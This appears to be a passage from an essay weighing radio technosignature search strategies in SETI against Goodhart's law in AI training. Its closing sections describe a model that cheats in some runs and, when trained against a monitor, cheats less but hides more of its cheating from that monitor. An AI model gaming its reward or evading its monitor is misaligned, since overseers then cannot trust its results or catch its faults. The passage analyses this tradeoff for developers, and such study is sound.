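| Filters against tones with no drift, short bursts and isolated bright spots | 14,168 blocks |
| Inspection by eye | 75 signals |

The team attributed all 75 signals to interference. In the cases it describes in detail, a similar signal appeared at almost the same frequency when the telescope was pointing at another star.

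All 75 signals were narrow, drifting tones. Many of the 14,168 blocks contained other shapes, but the later steps brought back much of the old criterion. The filter against bursts can reject real pulses, and the inspectors required a signal to appear in all three on-star pointings. The search also skipped about 30% of the frequencies, which held about 95% of all signals. Painter and colleagues acknowledge that their filters bias the search towards some kinds of signal, but without them people would have had to inspect 175,160 blocks.

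Kurtosis also misses wideband signals that behave like noise and fill a block evenly. Such a signal makes the readings larger without changing the shape of their distribution, so the kurtosis stays near zero.

### Looking for wideband leakage

Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, proposes a way to find the combined output of millions of transmitters on a planet, which would look like a weak radio source across a wide range of frequencies. He estimates that Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz. If leakage grows in proportion to energy use, a civilisation that used a thousand times as much energy would leak about 400,000 watts per hertz.

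A drift of a few hertz makes no difference to a signal this wide, so astronomers can add up observations for as long as they like without trying different drift rates. Noise falls with the square root of observing time, so the faintest source detectable in 1,000 hours is a tenth as bright as the faintest detectable in 10. Garrett calculates that in 1,000 hours, a worldwide network of telescopes that included the Square Kilometre Array could detect the more advanced civilisation from 326 light-years away.

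However, a signal's width no longer distinguishes transmitters from natural sources, since galaxies, flaring stars and pulsars also emit over wide ranges of frequency. Garrett would therefore look for several signs together. The source should be very compact, move across the sky with a nearby star, and show almost no polarisation. Its spectrum should be uneven, for example with sharp edges where regulators have divided up the frequencies. Using some of these signs again means assuming that aliens organise their technology as humans do. A planet with a few huge transmitters instead of millions of small ones might well produce polarised emission and fail the test.

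Croft (2026) tried the approach on existing data in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*. The Very Large Array's VLA Sky Survey has mapped most of the sky at 2 to 4 GHz several times since 2017. Croft compared its first catalogue of radio sources with stars up to 326 light-years away and found 51 close matches, only one or two of which should be due to chance. Fifty were natural emitters of known kinds, such as flare stars and close pairs of active stars. The remaining source, near the red dwarf LSPM J1943+5337, does not coincide with the star and probably lies far behind it.

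Croft then measured the radio brightness at almost every star's position in each pass of the survey, whether or not the catalogue listed a source there. Some stars emit radio waves naturally. Red dwarfs flare, so he counted a detection at a red dwarf as a possible transmitter only if it exceeded 10 billion watts per hertz, which he considers brighter than any plausible flare. He applied the same threshold to larger stars that showed signs of a companion, and excluded known classes of strong emitter. This left 32,985 stars, or 16% of the sample, at which a detection of any brightness would count. One of them had a steady source, compared with 1.3 expected by chance, and the emission came from a point slightly to one side of the star. Two other stars each passed the threshold only once, which is also consistent with chance.

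The next table shows the results under looser rules. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the share of stars with a steady transmitter above a billion watts per hertz.

| Stars at which every detection counts | Stars tested | Steady detections | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger stars that appear single | 32,666 | 1 | 0.015% |
| Larger stars, with or without signs of a companion | 46,206 | 7 | 0.028% |
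| Red dwarfs | 159,937 | 72 | 0.055% |

Counting every detection at a red dwarf means that no transmitter there is dismissed as a flare. But red dwarfs produce 72 times as many detections as single larger stars, though there are only nearly five times as many of them, and their upper limit is weaker despite the larger sample. One red dwarf, G 133-48, is a steady radio source. Croft thinks magnetic activity is the natural explanation but concedes that the source's brightness alone cannot rule out a transmitter.

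Croft adopted the rule about companions after seeing the detections. Without it, he would have had seven steady detections, compared with the 1.6 expected by chance. The rule is reasonable, because eight of the eleven detections he examined came from the 29% of stars with signs of a companion, and close pairs often emit radio waves. But it would also discard a real transmitter of ordinary brightness in a double-star system. Croft discloses the timing and gives the limit with and without the rule, and the two values differ by only a factor of about two.

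The search's more serious limitation is its low sensitivity. For a typical star, it could detect only transmitters above about 400 million watts per hertz, a thousand times Garrett's estimate for an advanced civilisation. It could have detected Earth's leakage from no more than about a quarter of a light-year away. For a narrow tone, it was about 46,000 times less sensitive than Price and colleagues' survey, and the telescope's software would probably have deleted a very bright tone as interference. A wideband search like this can therefore supplement a narrowband one but not replace it.

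### Standing out from the background

Narrow tones are a good criterion because nature produces nothing like them. *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien* (Brooks, Janin and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to other backgrounds. Several species of firefly may flash in the same place, and each has evolved a pattern that females can tell apart from the rest. Flashing also attracts predators, so males do better if they flash briefly. A civilisation could likewise choose a signal that differs from the natural sources around it, and astronomers could recognise the contrast without understanding any message.

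For the background, Brooks and colleagues used 158 pulsars, the spinning remnants of stars, whose radio beams reach Earth as regular pulses. Their artificial signals also switch on and off at regular intervals. The model searches for the signal with the lowest cost:

cost = *w* × similarity + (1 − *w*) × energy

The signal's similarity to a pulsar is the longest time the two can be in the same state, on or off, divided by the longer of their periods. The model averages this over all the pulsars. Energy is the share of time that the signal is on, and *w* is the weight the sender gives to standing out.

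A sender who cared only about standing out (*w* = 1) would pulse about 40 times a second and be on 36% of the time. At every lower weight the team tried, the best signal was on only about 0.4% of the time. At *w* = 0.8, the shorter pulses reduce the energy part of the cost by about 7 percentage points, which evidently outweighs any loss of contrast.

Brooks and colleagues also scored the real pulsars as if they might be artificial. With *w* = 1, two of them did at least as well as the designed signal. Both are probably natural pulsars that spin unusually fast because they have drawn in gas from a companion star. When the team let the model use equally short periods, it found an artificial signal that did better than both. The score therefore favors anything rare, including rare natural objects, and the best signal depends on the range of periods the researchers allow.

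The model does not assume that aliens would send something humans find meaningful. But it does not help with leakage, and it requires a sender who knows which pulsars are visible from Earth and can use roughly 10²³ watts to match their brightness. Brooks and colleagues call it a toy model and a thought experiment. A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, suggested the opposite strategy, in which the sender imitates a pulsar, because astronomers already look for pulsars, and puts the message between the pulses. Astronomers who look for contrast would miss that sender, so they still have to guess what the sender expects them to do.

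### Using criteria with different gaps

Astronomers can also run several searches that miss different signals. If two searches each find 40% of all real signals, the share they find together depends on how much their misses overlap.

| The two searches | Signals found by at least one |
|---|---|
| They miss exactly the same signals | 40% |
| Each finds 80% of narrow signals, independently, and no wide ones | 48% |
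| Their misses are independent across all signals | 64% |
| One finds 80% of narrow signals and the other finds 80% of wide ones | 80% |

If two searches each miss 60% of signals and their misses are independent, both miss a signal 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so at least one catches it 64% of the time. Two good narrowband searches do worse than this because both miss signals that aren't narrowband, even if each catches many of the tones that the other misses.

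If astronomers accept anything that either search flags, the combined false positive rate is roughly the sum of the two searches' rates. If they accept only what both flag, they will get fewer false alarms, but they will find just 16% of real signals if the searches miss signals independently. They would therefore do best to follow up anything that either search flags, and to demand more agreement before announcing a discovery.

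Painter and colleagues found some evidence that real searches pick up different signals. Their software selected only three of the eight top signals from Price and colleagues' survey and five of the eight from Ma and colleagues' search. But it found several dozen comparable signals that Price and colleagues had not highlighted in the same observations. All of these signals were probably interference, so the comparison doesn't show what share of genuine signals the searches would catch together. Some of the differences came from simple choices, such as which frequencies to skip.

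Sheikh's nine axes of merit can help astronomers choose searches that complement each other. Besides ambiguity, they include how inevitably a civilisation would produce a technosignature, how far the technosignature goes beyond human technology, and how much information it would provide. Radio and laser messages do well on ambiguity because no known natural source resembles them, but poorly on inevitability because somebody has to decide to send them. Any Dyson sphere must give off waste heat, but dust around a star produces a similar glow. A programme that includes both kinds of search will probably have fewer gaps than one that funds only one.

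Sheikh warns against using the nine axes as a quantitative measure, because the weights would depend on personal beliefs about matters such as how common civilisations are and how long they last. Suppose a funding body calculates a weighted total from two of the axes. Radio searches score 9 for being unambiguous and 3 for inevitability, while waste-heat searches score 3 and 9. With weights of 60% and 40%, radio totals 6.6 and waste heat 5.4. Swapping the weights reverses the totals.

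The total would also become one more proxy, and teams competing for money would have a reason to propose whatever raised it. Even without that pressure, it would be an imperfect measure because it rates each search separately. A tenth radio search could outscore the first search for waste heat, even though it would miss much the same civilisations as the other nine.

### Keeping a measure out of training

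AI developers can keep a measure informative by not training on it, as Google did in the run whose penalty ignored the model's written reasoning. This addresses Goodhart's law directly, but developers give up a way to correct the model, even when the measure reveals a problem.

A team can also make a held-back measure less reliable by using it to choose between systems. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a detector, each with a true recall of 80%, and tests them all on the same 100 held-back signals. If luck affects each version independently, the best one will typically find about 87 of the signals. The team would then overstate that version's recall by about seven points, even though it never trained the detector on those signals. On a fresh set of 100 signals, the same version would find about 80.

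This practice transfers well to SETI, where the SETI@home team generated new artificial signals after finishing its software. But new signals will not reveal a coverage gap if the same people always make them narrow and continuous. An outsider could design a set that includes pulses, bursts and wideband signals, and keep the shapes secret until the team has finalized its software. The test would then check for both overtuning and some coverage gaps, although it could include only shapes that somebody had thought of.

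### Limiting how hard a proxy is optimised

Developers can also stop training early, or pick the best of a few answers instead of the best of thousands. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, moderate optimisation improved the answers and further optimisation made them worse. Stopping too soon gives up some of the possible improvement, and the proxy keeps rising even after the answers start getting worse, so developers need a held-back measure to tell when to stop.

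Training on an imperfect proxy can still be much better than not training at all. If a model has never learned from people's preferences, its answers may be poor enough that the proxy can't make them much worse. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* curve, even answers somewhat past the peak are better than the starting model's. In Neth's model, too, maximising a proxy may improve on the present, even if it falls short of the best outcome.

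The case for training against a proxy is weaker when the proxy is also the main way of noticing failures. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90 of these. Training against the monitor reduces the cheating to 40 runs, of which the monitor catches only 20. Detected cases fall by 70, but undetected cases rise by 10. The training is worthwhile if an undetected case does less than seven times as much harm as a detected one. That may be true of a program that formats documents, where a user will soon notice a fault, but it is less likely for one that controls payments.

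Limiting optimisation is less useful in SETI, because a program that looks only for narrow tones will miss wideband leakage however little its designers tune it. Limits could help with learned detectors and adjustable filters, because a team could stop tuning when recall began to fall on a held-back set of unfamiliar signals. The team would then need another unused set for the final test, because it had used the first to decide when to stop.
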